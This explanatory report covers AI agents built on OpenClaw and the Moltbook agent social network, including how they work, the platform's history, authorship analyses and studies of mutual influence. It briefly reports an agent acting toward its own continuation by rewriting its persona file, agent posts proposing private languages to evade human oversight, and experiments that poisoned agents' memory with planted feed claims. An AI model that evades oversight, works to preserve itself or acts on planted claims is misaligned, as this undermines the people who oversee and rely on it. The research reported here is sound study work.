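# AI agents on social platforms and the unpredictability of their collective behaviour

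## What are persistent AI agents, and how do they meet on a social platform?

A persistent AI agent is a program that runs a language model repeatedly, lets it act through tools such as a web browser or a command line, and keeps text between runs so that later runs can draw on earlier ones. Since early 2026, such agents have had their own social networks. On Moltbook, a site laid out like Reddit that opened that January, agents post, comment and vote while people mostly watch. Agents read each other's writing there, and what they read affects what they write next. How predictable the outcome is depends a good deal on how the agents work.

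### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the context, and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. Ordinary use does not change the network, so if an agent behaves differently this week from last week, and nobody has changed the model or its settings, the cause is either chance or a different context.

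Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters. The network gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are two candidate tokens and one scores one point higher than the other. The software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at $T = 1$, 88% at $T = 0.5$, and 62% at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, that probability approaches 100%. Each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next one, so an unlikely draw in the first line of a post can change everything after it.

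An agent is a language model run in a loop, with tools that let it read, write and act without a human prompting each step. The standard example is OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published, under another name, in November 2025. It runs on the owner's machine, calls a model such as Claude or GPT, and takes the owner's messages through WhatsApp and similar apps. In the loop that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, the model receives its context and outputs a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again. The core tools in OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* read, write and edit files and execute commands, including commands that post on a social network.

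The persona is the stored text that sets out an agent's identity and how it should behave. OpenClaw keeps it mainly in a plain text file, SOUL.md, and uses other files for the agent's name, its operating instructions and a profile of its owner. The software copies these files into the context at the start of each session. The agent can also edit any of them, as Bau Lab, a Northeastern University research group that runs several such agents, explains in *OpenClaw AI Agents*. Moltbook cannot read the files because they stay on the owner's machine, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026).

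A persona can therefore drift. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents run on modified OpenClaw software, each with a fixed budget. One of them spent most of its daily money on being woken every five minutes. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent chose itself a name and rewrote its SOUL file as a greeting to whichever run came next. The researchers had removed OpenClaw's default text against self-preservation, so this case doesn't show how often ordinary agents do such things.

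Memory means the notes or logs that an agent keeps between sessions and rereads. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what the software saves to disk. One file, MEMORY.md, holds lasting facts and loads at the start of every session. Daily notes hold the rest. Today's and yesterday's notes load when the owner starts a fresh session, and the agent has to search for older ones. When a long session nears the limit of the context window, the software prompts the agent to save what matters, then replaces the older turns with a summary.

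Sources disagree about whether agents on Moltbook have persistent memory. The model starts each session blank, but OpenClaw, as its developers ship it, does keep memory across sessions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.3 million Moltbook posts, describes the agents as having no persistent memory across sessions, which is true only of the model. It is hard to establish from outside how many agents keep useful notes on what they read at Moltbook, because the notes are on the owners' machines too.

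The last part is the heartbeat, a timer that wakes an agent at regular intervals to check its feed and decide whether to act. The default interval is thirty minutes, or an hour with some kinds of login, according to OpenClaw's documentation from before version 2.0 (August 2026). At each heartbeat, the software sends the model a standing instruction to read and follow a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the owner never sees.

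### One post, from agent A to agent B

In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) quotes a real post in which an agent reported that its owner had given it remote control of an Android phone. The agent had opened a map and scrolled through TikTok, and it linked to a setup guide. We refer to this agent as agent A. Agent B and the events that follow are invented, but each step uses existing technology.

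Agent A joined because its owner sent it a link to an instruction file on Moltbook's site. The agent registered an account, and the owner confirmed it by email and with a post on X. The file also contained an instruction to add an item to the agent's own heartbeat checklist, so that it would fetch a second file from Moltbook at intervals and follow that as well. Willison saw an interval of four hours or more on 30 January 2026. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, it changed to thirty minutes on 5 February.

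When the timer fires, agent A fetches Moltbook's checklist and then the feed. Its context now holds its persona, its memory, the checklist and other agents' posts. The model writes a post about the phone, and the software sends it. From 25 February, an agent also had to solve a maths puzzle before a new post became public. An owner can also steer the agent by dictating a post, and a reader of the site might not be able to tell.

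All agents that follow the instructions fetch the same checklist, so it influences thousands of them. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote it and added the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." Posts per day fell from 33,868 to 17,616. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the drop to that line. This is plausible, but they had only four days of data after the change and no group of agents that kept the old checklist. They also conclude that agents ignore mild advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. The evidence on voting is weaker, since the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% after upvoting became a step.

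Next the platform ranks A's post. Moltbook offers feeds by "Hot", "New" and "Top". Formulas for "Hot" generally mix votes with freshness, and *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) gives one, adapted from Reddit's for a simulated network:

$$s(p) = \operatorname{sign}(v_p)\,\log_{10}\max(|v_p|, 1) + \frac{t_p - t_0}{800}$$

Here $v_p$ is the post's likes minus its dislikes, $t_p$ is the time of posting in seconds and $t_0$ is a fixed starting date. A tenfold increase in net likes raises a post's score as much as being posted 800 seconds later, so a post with 100 net likes ties with one posted about 27 minutes later that has one. Early votes matter most, since going from 1 net like to 10 raises the score as much as going from 10 to 100. In this simulation, a comment also adds a like to the post. The researchers then add random noise to the scores separately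 for each agent, so that two agents awake at the same moment see different lists. Moltbook's own constants may well be different.

Agent B wakes, finds A's post near the top of its feed and replies. Replies can come quickly, and the median time to a first comment on Moltbook was 55 seconds. Agent B also records in its daily notes that an agent can control an Android phone remotely and that a guide exists. A week later, somebody on the platform asks how to automate a phone. Agent B searches its notes, finds the entry and writes a post recommending the method. By then A's post has dropped out of view in the feed, and agent C, reading B's post, can't tell where the idea came from unless B links to A's post.

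Claims that an agent reads in its feed can be saved to its memory files and influence its later output. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who built a private replica of Moltbook and planted misleading claims about software security, finance and academic references in what OpenClaw agents read during heartbeats. Within the same session, the claims misled the agents' later answers in up to 61% of cases, especially when other accounts seemed to agree. Routine saving carried the claims into long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, and up to 76% of answers in a later session showed their influence. These are the highest rates across conditions, not averages, and the researchers measured answers to owners rather than new posts.

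It may work less well now. Zhang and colleagues tested the version of 24 January 2026, and OpenClaw describes a newer memory system in which a background process promotes daily notes into MEMORY.md and excludes material from untrusted sources. Agent B's line about the phone would probably stay in the daily notes, which are searchable but don't load automatically after the second day.

The example can be put compactly. Agent $i$'s next output is a random draw from

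$$P_i(\text{output} \mid \text{persona}_i, \text{memory}_i, \text{feed}_i)$$

Agent $i$'s persona initially comes from its owner. Its feed contains other agents' outputs, ordered partly by other agents' votes, and its memory contains whatever it saved from earlier feeds. Each agent is therefore part of every other agent's environment, directly through the feed and with a delay through memory. Testing agent $i$ alone with an empty feed doesn't show what it will do on the platform. Predicting that would require knowing what the other agents will write, which depends partly on agent $i$.

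Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of those who posted on Moltbook never returned to their own threads, so agent A would most likely never have seen B's reply. But B's later post can still reach A through the ordinary feed and influence it there.

### Open networks, controlled experiments and open-endedness

Moltbook is an open network, a platform that agents from many owners, running different models, can join, use and leave, with no fixed end. In a controlled experiment, the researcher fixes the agents, their task, which agents can see which others, and when the experiment stops. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs on a replica of Moltbook. On the live site, the claims they planted would have reached strangers' agents, and other traffic would have made it impossible to isolate cause and effect.

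The drawback of a simulated society is that the experimenter has already chosen much of what can happen. Zerhoudi and colleagues go further and argue that such societies are built to bring out social behaviour, because their designers give the agents goals and a social setting that Moltbook's agents lack. Openness does not depend on size. Masumori and colleagues had only six agents, but these agents dealt with real people and services whose behaviour no experimenter had scripted.

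"Open-ended" is a different idea from "open", and the two are easy to run together. Loosely, an open-ended system keeps producing new kinds of outcome, so that nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this exact. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be posts, tools or moves in a game. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time $t$ predicts the one at a later time $T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ measures the error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions. The first is novelty:

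$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

If the observer stops learning at time $t$, then however far ahead one looks, something still later will be harder to predict. The second is learnability:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Learnability means that seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues illustrate the need for both novelty and learnability with a television that shows random noise. Once the observer has worked out the statistics of the noise, nothing further is novel. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, the observer sees plenty of novelty but can't use past channels to predict the next one, so learnability is missing.

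Even a busy, open network would not be open-ended if its thousands of agents repeated one another. Conversely, Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended for human observers, although it always played within the rules of Go. Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer, what goes into the error measure, and how long the observer watches. Someone who tracks only the number of posts a day may soon stop being surprised by a platform that still surprises someone tracking ideas. In one of Hughes and colleagues' examples, an agent trained on billions of simulated task variants, novelty began to level off after about a month.

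Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, suggest how a population of agents could meet the definition. Agents write tools and skills and leave them in a common store, where other agents pick them up and recombine them, so what an agent can do grows from inside the system. Past data would remain useful for forecasting, but any forecasting model frozen on a given date would later be less accurate on some new observations than on any earlier ones.

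### History

The design goes back to *Generative Agents*, a 2023 project in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 agents into Smallville, a simulated small town. Each agent kept a log of its observations and used it to make plans. The researchers gave one agent the idea of a Valentine's Day party, and the agents spread the invitations themselves. OpenClaw's developers credit this work for part of their memory design. In 2024, the company Altera ran Project Sid, which put groups of agents into the video game Minecraft, the largest with a thousand or more. The project studied how the agents took on roles, changed collective rules and passed on culture. In both projects, the researchers ran the world and every agent in it.

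That changed in 2026, once private owners could run persistent agents at home and send them wherever they liked. Moltbook claimed more than 1.5 million registered agents within weeks of opening. Zhang and colleagues cite a directory that listed over fifty sites for agents by February, including microblogs, games and a professional network.

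## What happened on Moltbook, and how much of it was the agents' own doing?

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. He said he had directed an AI assistant to build the site and had not written any of the code. Li reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. By 31 January the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day. Some of those posts became international news, and people still disagree about who was behind them.

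### From launch to Meta

The most famous posts date from the first three days. On 29 January an account announced a religion, Crustafarianism, whose symbols were crustaceans and moulting. The founding post declared that "The Church of Molt is open" and that 63 seats for prophets remained. Manifestos against humanity followed in the early hours of 30 January. Other posts proposed private languages for agents. Beltoft and colleagues later analysed more than 500 such proposals, whose stated aims ranged from saving tokens to evading human oversight.

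Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". A cryptocurrency named MOLT launched alongside it and rose by more than 1,800% in a day, so some people stood to profit if the agents looked remarkable.

On 31 January, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* revealed that a misconfigured database let anybody post as any agent on Moltbook. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found that he could also rewrite existing posts. According to Fortune (2026), he said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had made a post. Moltbook went offline, fixed the flaw and reset every agent's key. Since anyone could have altered posts before then, the record of the first few days is not entirely reliable.

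Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, joined Moltbook without using the flaw. He copied the commands agents use to register and post, and ran them himself. *The Verge* linked several prominent accounts to people with something to promote. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, found that some of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

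In February, Moltbook introduced a maths puzzle to keep humans out. Its text is lobster-themed and garbled, and its time limit is easier for a language model to meet than for a person. But a person can get past it with a script that sends the puzzle to a model. Passing the check therefore shows at most that a model solved the puzzle, and a person may still have written the post. The check also led to the brief, mistaken suspension of eudaemon_0, one of the most obviously automated accounts on the site.

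Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March and said the team would join its Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Before the deal, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said he didn't find the site particularly interesting, though the idea of humans sneaking onto it amused him.

Moltbook was still running in late 2026 but seems to have become much quieter. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Moltbook with Reddit, counts 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments up to 31 July. A public dataset used in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) contains 2.36 million posts from January to March alone. If both counts are roughly complete, the average fell from about 37,500 posts a day in the first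 two months to about 7,300 from April to July. This comparison is rough because the datasets were collected separately.

### How many agents were there?

In early February, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. That figure counted registered accounts, which Wiz traced to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Nothing stopped one person from registering accounts in a loop, and many owners never started their agents. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected every agent that had posted by 2 February and found 20,894, about 1.3% of the 1.6 million accounts the site displayed that day.

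Even the number of owners is uncertain, because each X account in these data is counted as a separate owner. Li found 18,651 accounts, 31% of which had no followers. Some of those may be spare accounts belonging to people already counted.

Registrations kept rising. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2.6 million by 12 February. On 6 June the site displayed 2,895,874 registered agents and 206,839 "human-verified" ones. An agent gets that label when a person claims it through X, so the label doesn't show whether the agent chooses its own posts.

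The number of active agents depends on what counts as active. Between January and March, 174,458 agents posted or commented at least once, but far fewer stayed. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of how owners keep their agents' writing fresh, started with 181,946 agents and found only 1,595 with at least ten pieces of writing, four active weeks and some activity in the last twelve weeks. Most of what researchers know about Moltbook therefore concerns agents that were active only briefly.

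### Sorting accounts by the timing of their posts

Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, looked for human steering in the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals. A person who tells an agent to post can do so at any moment, which breaks the rhythm. For each account, Li measured the gaps between successive posts and divided their standard deviation $\sigma$ by their mean $\mu$. The result is the coefficient of variation:

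$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Suppose two accounts each post every four hours on average. One has gaps of 4, 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours, which gives a coefficient of variation of 0.08. The other has gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 9, 0.5 and 10 hours, which gives 1.13. Li would call the steady account autonomous and the erratic one human-influenced. The calculation excludes comments, because an agent may reply as soon as somebody mentions it.

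The data cover 226,938 posts up to 10 February, and Li sorted the accounts with at least five posts into five classes:

| Class | CoV | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very regular | below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% |
| Regular | 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% |
| Mixed | 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Irregular | 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Very irregular | above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li judged 15.3% of these accounts to be autonomous and 54.8% to be influenced by people, with the rest unclear. But the table covers only 9,838 accounts. The other 46,094 in the data, or 82%, had posted too seldom to classify, so these figures don't show that people were behind most of the agents on Moltbook.

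There are also good reasons to doubt that irregular timing means a human. An agent may wake on schedule, read the feed and post nothing. Suppose that it wakes at exact intervals and posts with probability $p$ each time, with no person involved. The gaps between its posts then follow a geometric distribution, for which

$$\mathrm{CoV} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

An agent that posts at half its heartbeats has a CoV of 0.71, so Li's method would class it as mixed. It would have to post at more than three quarters of them to fall below 0.5. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosopher's study of early Moltbook posts, lists other causes of irregular timing, such as a laptop that shuts down, an owner who runs out of tokens, or a mention that wakes the agent early. Moltbook also shortened its recommended interval in the middle of the period Li studied, so an agent that obeyed both the old and new instructions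 would look erratic.

The shutdown causes a larger problem. If an agent made 20 posts exactly four hours apart, except for a 44-hour shutdown partway through, its CoV would be about 1.5, and Li's method would count it as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Li discards gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown.

This matters because the shutdown is also Li's main evidence that the method works. Because the keys were reset, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and Li expected those who were actively steering their agents to do so first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. However, the shutdown left a long gap in the record of any account that posted both before and after it, and that gap alone could make many of the early returners look irregular. An attentive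 owner might also reconnect an agent quickly and then leave it to run by itself.

Li's account of the restart isn't consistent either. Elsewhere in the paper, the share of autonomous accounts jumps from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% just after it, which Li attributes to heartbeat-driven agents coming back before the humans did. Li also gives the start of the shutdown as 31 January in one place and 1 February in another, and only the later date fits the stated length of 44 hours. Yet Li counts comments from 2 February, when the site should have been down whichever start date is right.

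The first version of Li's paper, dated 7 February, used 91,792 posts and reported that timing agreed with independent evidence from the content of posts and the accounts' owners. The version of 12 February used more than twice as many posts, and the agreement disappeared. Accounts with irregular timing were no more likely to post promotional or task-like text, and their owners' profiles didn't differ significantly. Li takes this to mean that the measures capture separate aspects of human influence. It could also mean that timing doesn't measure human influence very well. Li acknowledges having no set of posts with known authors to settle this, and warns that errors may remain in a paper finished in under three weeks.

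### Where the viral stories came from

Li's best-known result concerns six themes that made headlines. For each, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest match and looked up the timing class of the account behind it. Li also compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Share of content before and after | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
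| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | fell 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed | 0.43% to 0.06% | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Unknown | 17.2% to 4.4% | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 0.75% to 0.48% | Unclear |

No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but this could be chance, since only about 15% of classifiable accounts counted as autonomous. If six classifiable accounts were picked at random, there would be a 37% chance that none was autonomous. Li could classify the first account for four of the themes, and with four accounts the chance rises to about 51%.

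The account that started the manifestos had an inconclusive CoV of 0.88, so the verdict on them depends on their decline after the restart. Li left this theme undecided in the first version of the paper, but in the later version treats a fall of more than half as a sign that a theme needed people to keep it going. However, "my human", the phrase agents use for their owners, fell almost fourfold, and Li attributes that to a disruption of the platform's own suggestions. Any theme's decline could also have other causes. The novelty may have worn off, or the mix of accounts may have changed, as promotional posts rose from 20% to 28% of the total after the restart.

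The method is uncertain when applied to a single account, as the consciousness theme shows. Li traces that theme to a post of 28 January about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and considers text like that more likely to come from a human. The description fits "Error Correction is Everywhere", a post by an account called Dominus. Lewis found that on the same night Dominus published a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one, which is faster than anyone can type. A person might still have asked for the original post, but the account was certainly running software that could write without a person.

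Religion and hostility to humans each made up around half a percent of the content before the shutdown. *Agents in the Wild*, a study of the site's first nine days, found 21 posts friendly to humans for every hostile one. Whoever wrote the manifestos, people on other sites chose which screenshots to spread, and their choice gave outsiders a misleading picture of Moltbook.

Li also reports that human influence fades quickly in replies, with a half-life of 0.58 reply levels in threads that people started and 0.72 in autonomous ones. The evidence is thin, because the reported figures are mostly word counts from 267 threads, and a short reply under a long post doesn't show that the agents have forgotten what the post was about.

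### Other tests of authorship

Lewis looked for accounts that posted too fast to be human. The agent eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, almost half of them within five seconds of the previous one. Two comments, each over 700 characters long, appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart. Speed is a stronger test than regularity, because no person could type comments that fast.

Speed doesn't show who decided what the software should write, though. Li found four accounts that together produced 32% of all comments in the early data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments typically came 12 seconds apart, and Li concludes that one person was running all four with a script. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a security company's analysis, describes an even plainer case. The slogan "No more humans" came from a person,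 but two fully automated accounts, probably belonging to one operator, published 4,999 posts carrying it in a single minute on 31 January.

Luo and colleagues used two filters to find accounts that people might be running by hand. The first flags accounts with several human habits, such as long daily breaks and few posts at night, and it caught 8.8% of their 10,659 agents. It defines night by US Eastern time, so it can miss a person in Asia who posts during the day. The second, Li's rule of a CoV above 1.0, caught 20.1%. That is compatible with Li's 54.8% because Luo and colleagues divide by all the agents in their sample, including those with very few posts, and their data end on 2 February.

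Their study mainly compared what agents wrote on Moltbook with what their owners had written on X. They measured 43 features, including topics, mood and style, and on 37 of them agents resembled their own owners more than chance would predict. For example, owners who wrote about cryptocurrency tended to have agents that did too. The correlations are weak, at most about 0.17, but most remained when the researchers removed the accounts that either filter had flagged. The resemblance also appeared among agents with no public description, although these may still have detailed persona files that outsiders can't read.

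An owner can therefore influence what an agent writes without steering any particular post. The agent AI-Noon belongs to a Muslim household in Singapore that uses it for prayer reminders. On Moltbook, it explained how scholars of hadith, the reported sayings of the Prophet Muhammad, check each link in a chain of narrators. It compared this to error correction. Its owner may never have asked for the comment, but an agent with a different owner would probably not have written it. No test of timing would detect that influence.

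### Society, theatre or replay?

Some observers saw Moltbook as a first glimpse of a society of agents. According to DW, the technology writer Azeem Azhar argued that thousands of interacting agents produce something beyond what any one of them can do, an effect he calls "compositional complexity". *Agents in the Wild* describes governance, economies and organised religion appearing within three to five days. The evidence for this reading is the text of the posts and the amount of activity. But a post announcing a church does not show that a congregation exists, and the same study calls the interaction between agents hollow. A society would also require agents to change one another's behaviour, which researchers have measured separately.

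Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* called the episode "AI theater". The evidence for this is strongest for particular posts. Reporters got onto the site themselves, and investigators found people with products to sell behind some of the well-known accounts. The description is less convincing for the whole site. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, Scott Alexander expected owners' involvement to range from dictating text to telling an agent to post whatever it liked, but he pointed out that comments arrived too quickly and in too great a number for people to have dictated them all. He also sent his own agent to the site, and its comments were much like the others there. One agent is a small sample, but this is direct evidence that such writing doesn't need a human author.

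*The Economist* suggested a third explanation, that the agents were reproducing patterns from their training data, which include plenty of social media as well as science fiction about rebellious machines. Lewis's experience in 2024 supports this. She created a character on Butterflies, an app for chatbot personalities, and instructed it to apply existentialist philosophy to itself. Within hours it had drifted into playing an evil AI that wanted to destroy cities, though nobody had asked it to and it wasn't taking in what other bots wrote to it.

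Lewis nevertheless argues that training data can't account for everything on Moltbook. The models in use during the first week had finished training before the site existed, so when an agent described Moltbook, or a problem with its own memory file, the facts must have come from its context. This seems right about the facts, but it doesn't explain where the themes and tone came from. The Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a thing stays the same when all its parts are replaced, appears in 858 posts and comments in Lewis's data. The models had learned the puzzle in training, and the agents applied it to having their own files and models replaced.

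The context also encouraged agents to write this way. OpenClaw's template for the persona file opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." (Lewis checked the wording in April and July, so the January text may have differed.) Moltbook's instructions suggested starting a discussion about life as an agent. When thousands of agents receive the same few sentences, many will write about the same things at the same time, even without owners steering them or agents copying each other. An observer could easily mistake this for a shared culture.

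The three readings are compatible because they apply to different parts of what happened. Human steering explains the spam floods, much of the promotion and some of the famous screenshots, possibly including the founding of the church. It doesn't explain most of the ordinary comments, or what happened after a person planted an idea, because that person couldn't control how other people's agents responded to it.

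## Do agents on a social platform change one another's behaviour?

Agents on Moltbook react to the posts they see, but the evidence that this changes their later behaviour is weak. Several large studies have looked for such changes, with conflicting results. None had data on what each agent had read, so it is hard to tell whether an agent copied other agents or would have written the same thing anyway.

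### Who gets the attention

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses the largest dataset, which runs from 27 January to 6 October 2026. It contains 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents.

The number of comments per post is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few posts receive much of the total. On Moltbook, the 0.49% of posts with 100 comments or more hold about 62% of all comments. It is unclear whether that figure includes spam. Spam bots left about ten million comments on 33,578 posts, roughly half of all comments collected. De Marzo and colleagues left these posts out of their main analysis and still found a heavy tail.

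Other counts are just as lopsided. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) found that a tenth of the 17,417 agents in a snapshot from 2 February received nearly half of all incoming interactions. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites a study in which the top tenth of posts took 96.64% of upvotes. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that the busiest account in its data wrote 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes.

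Posts also lose attention much as posts on Twitter do. De Marzo and colleagues measured the percentage growth in a post's comment count every half hour. This growth falls with the post's age $t$ roughly as $t^{-1.23}$, so at ten hours it is about one seventeenth of what it was at one hour.

The clearest difference from human platforms concerns votes. If $S$ is the number of comments on a post and $U$ the average number of upvotes, then on Moltbook

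$$U \propto S^{0.79}$$

An exponent below 1 means that upvotes grow more slowly than discussion. A discussion ten times as large has about 6.2 times as many upvotes, and one a hundred times as large has about 38 times as many. On Reddit the exponent is close to 1. A general reluctance to upvote can't explain the lower exponent, because it would reduce upvotes by the same proportion at every size and leave the exponent at 1. De Marzo and colleagues also ruled out downvotes, the author's standing, contentious content, and the possibility that upvotes stop arriving before comments do, but they did not identify the cause.

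They suggest that the human-like patterns arise because agents follow majorities and favour popular content. That may be right, but these statistics don't test it, because a feed that ranks posts by votes and freshness would concentrate attention on a few recent posts even if no agent cared what the others thought. Similarly, Holtz (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* that heavy tails and short paths between accounts also occur in networks with no social interaction.

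### Replies mostly go one way

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* found that only about 25% of the Moltbook accounts that had posted or commented by 31 July had ever left a comment (45,507 of 183,565). On Reddit, the share was 41% over a similar period in 2008.

Reciprocity measures how often interaction runs in both directions. Count one link from an agent to each other agent it has ever replied to. If $L$ is the number of links and $M$ the number that have a matching link the other way, reciprocity is

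$$r = \frac{M}{L}$$

Holtz found reciprocity of 19.7% among 6,159 agents in the first three and a half days. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3% over 40 days, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.9% among 148,335 agents followed from 27 January to 28 February. *Agents in the Wild* also reports very low reciprocity.

The definition may explain part of the gap between Holtz's figure and the others. Holtz's network has 70,145 links between 63,246 pairs of agents, so 6,899 pairs had replied to each other. These pairs account for 19.7% of the links but only 10.9% of all pairs, and Feng and colleagues describe their measure in terms of pairs. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the four scripted accounts that Li found. They posted nearly all their comments on 5 February, after Holtz's data end, and an account that comments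 on thousands of posts creates thousands of links that hardly any agents return.

Comments often engage little with the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran a classifier over pairs of comments and posts, and found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of them and disagreement in only 0.01%. A comment that asks a question or tells a related story may well count as having no argumentative connection, so the figure doesn't mean that 64.6% of comments were off topic.

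These measures show that agents rarely hold conversations, but would not detect an agent that reads a post, saves something from it and uses it a week later without replying.

### Looking for lasting change

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested for lasting change more directly, using data from Moltbook's first few weeks. They turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared posts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

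Researchers first split the history of every agent with at least ten posts into an early and a late half. Most agents' topics shifted only modestly between the two halves. The shifts had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

The second test concerned votes. Take ten consecutive posts by one agent, and let $c_{top}$ be the average embedding of the three with the highest scores and $c_{bot}$ that of the three with the lowest. Let $c_{curr}$ be the average of all ten, $c_{next}$ the average of the agent's next ten posts, and $d$ the distance between two averages (1 minus their cosine similarity). The measure is

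$$NP = [d(c_{next}, c_{bot}) - d(c_{curr}, c_{bot})] - [d(c_{next}, c_{top}) - d(c_{curr}, c_{top})]$$

The measure is positive if an agent moves towards what scored well and away from what scored badly. The results centred on zero and looked almost the same when Li, Li and Zhou shuffled the scores at random.

This test may be weak, though, because votes are scarce. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger archive in which the median post had a score of zero. If most of an agent's ten posts have the same score, the choice of the best three and worst three is largely arbitrary.

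The third test asked whether agents become more like the posts they comment on. For each comment, Li, Li and Zhou compared the post it responded to with the commenter's previous twenty posts and its next twenty. As a baseline, they did the same with random posts from the same day. The average change was again about zero.

That is good evidence that agents' posts don't generally become more like the posts they comment on, but the test could easily miss an agent picking up one idea. Suppose agent B from the earlier example comments on A's post about controlling a phone, and one of B's next twenty posts recommends the method. If that post has a similarity of 0.8 to A's, and B's posts usually have a similarity of 0.3, the average over the twenty posts rises by only 0.025. An agent must also write 40 posts to fill both windows, while the average agent in Feng and colleagues' data wrote seven.

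Li, Li and Zhou found no lasting leaders either. A few accounts stood out in each day's replies, but they changed from day to day. When the researchers posted questions asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts, the answers didn't converge, and some referred to things that did not exist.

### Evidence that agents do respond

Feng and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion. They report that agents respond strongly to social rewards, converge on community norms and object when others break them.

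To study the effect of rewards, they found each agent's most upvoted post and computed the share of the agent's posts that came after it. They took a share above one half as a sign that the reward had encouraged the agent. The average share was about 60% for agents with the most karma (the site's running total of approval) and about 35% for agents in the middle of the ranking.

However, the expected share under pure chance isn't one half. If an agent has $n$ posts and each is equally likely to be the most upvoted, the expected share of posts after it is

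$$\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

This gives 33% for an agent with three posts and 49.5% for one with a hundred, so a share of 35% is about what chance would produce among agents with three or four posts. The 60% at the top is higher than chance, but Moltbook was busiest around its launch, so early posts had the most potential voters. An agent whose best-scoring post came early would have more posts after it.

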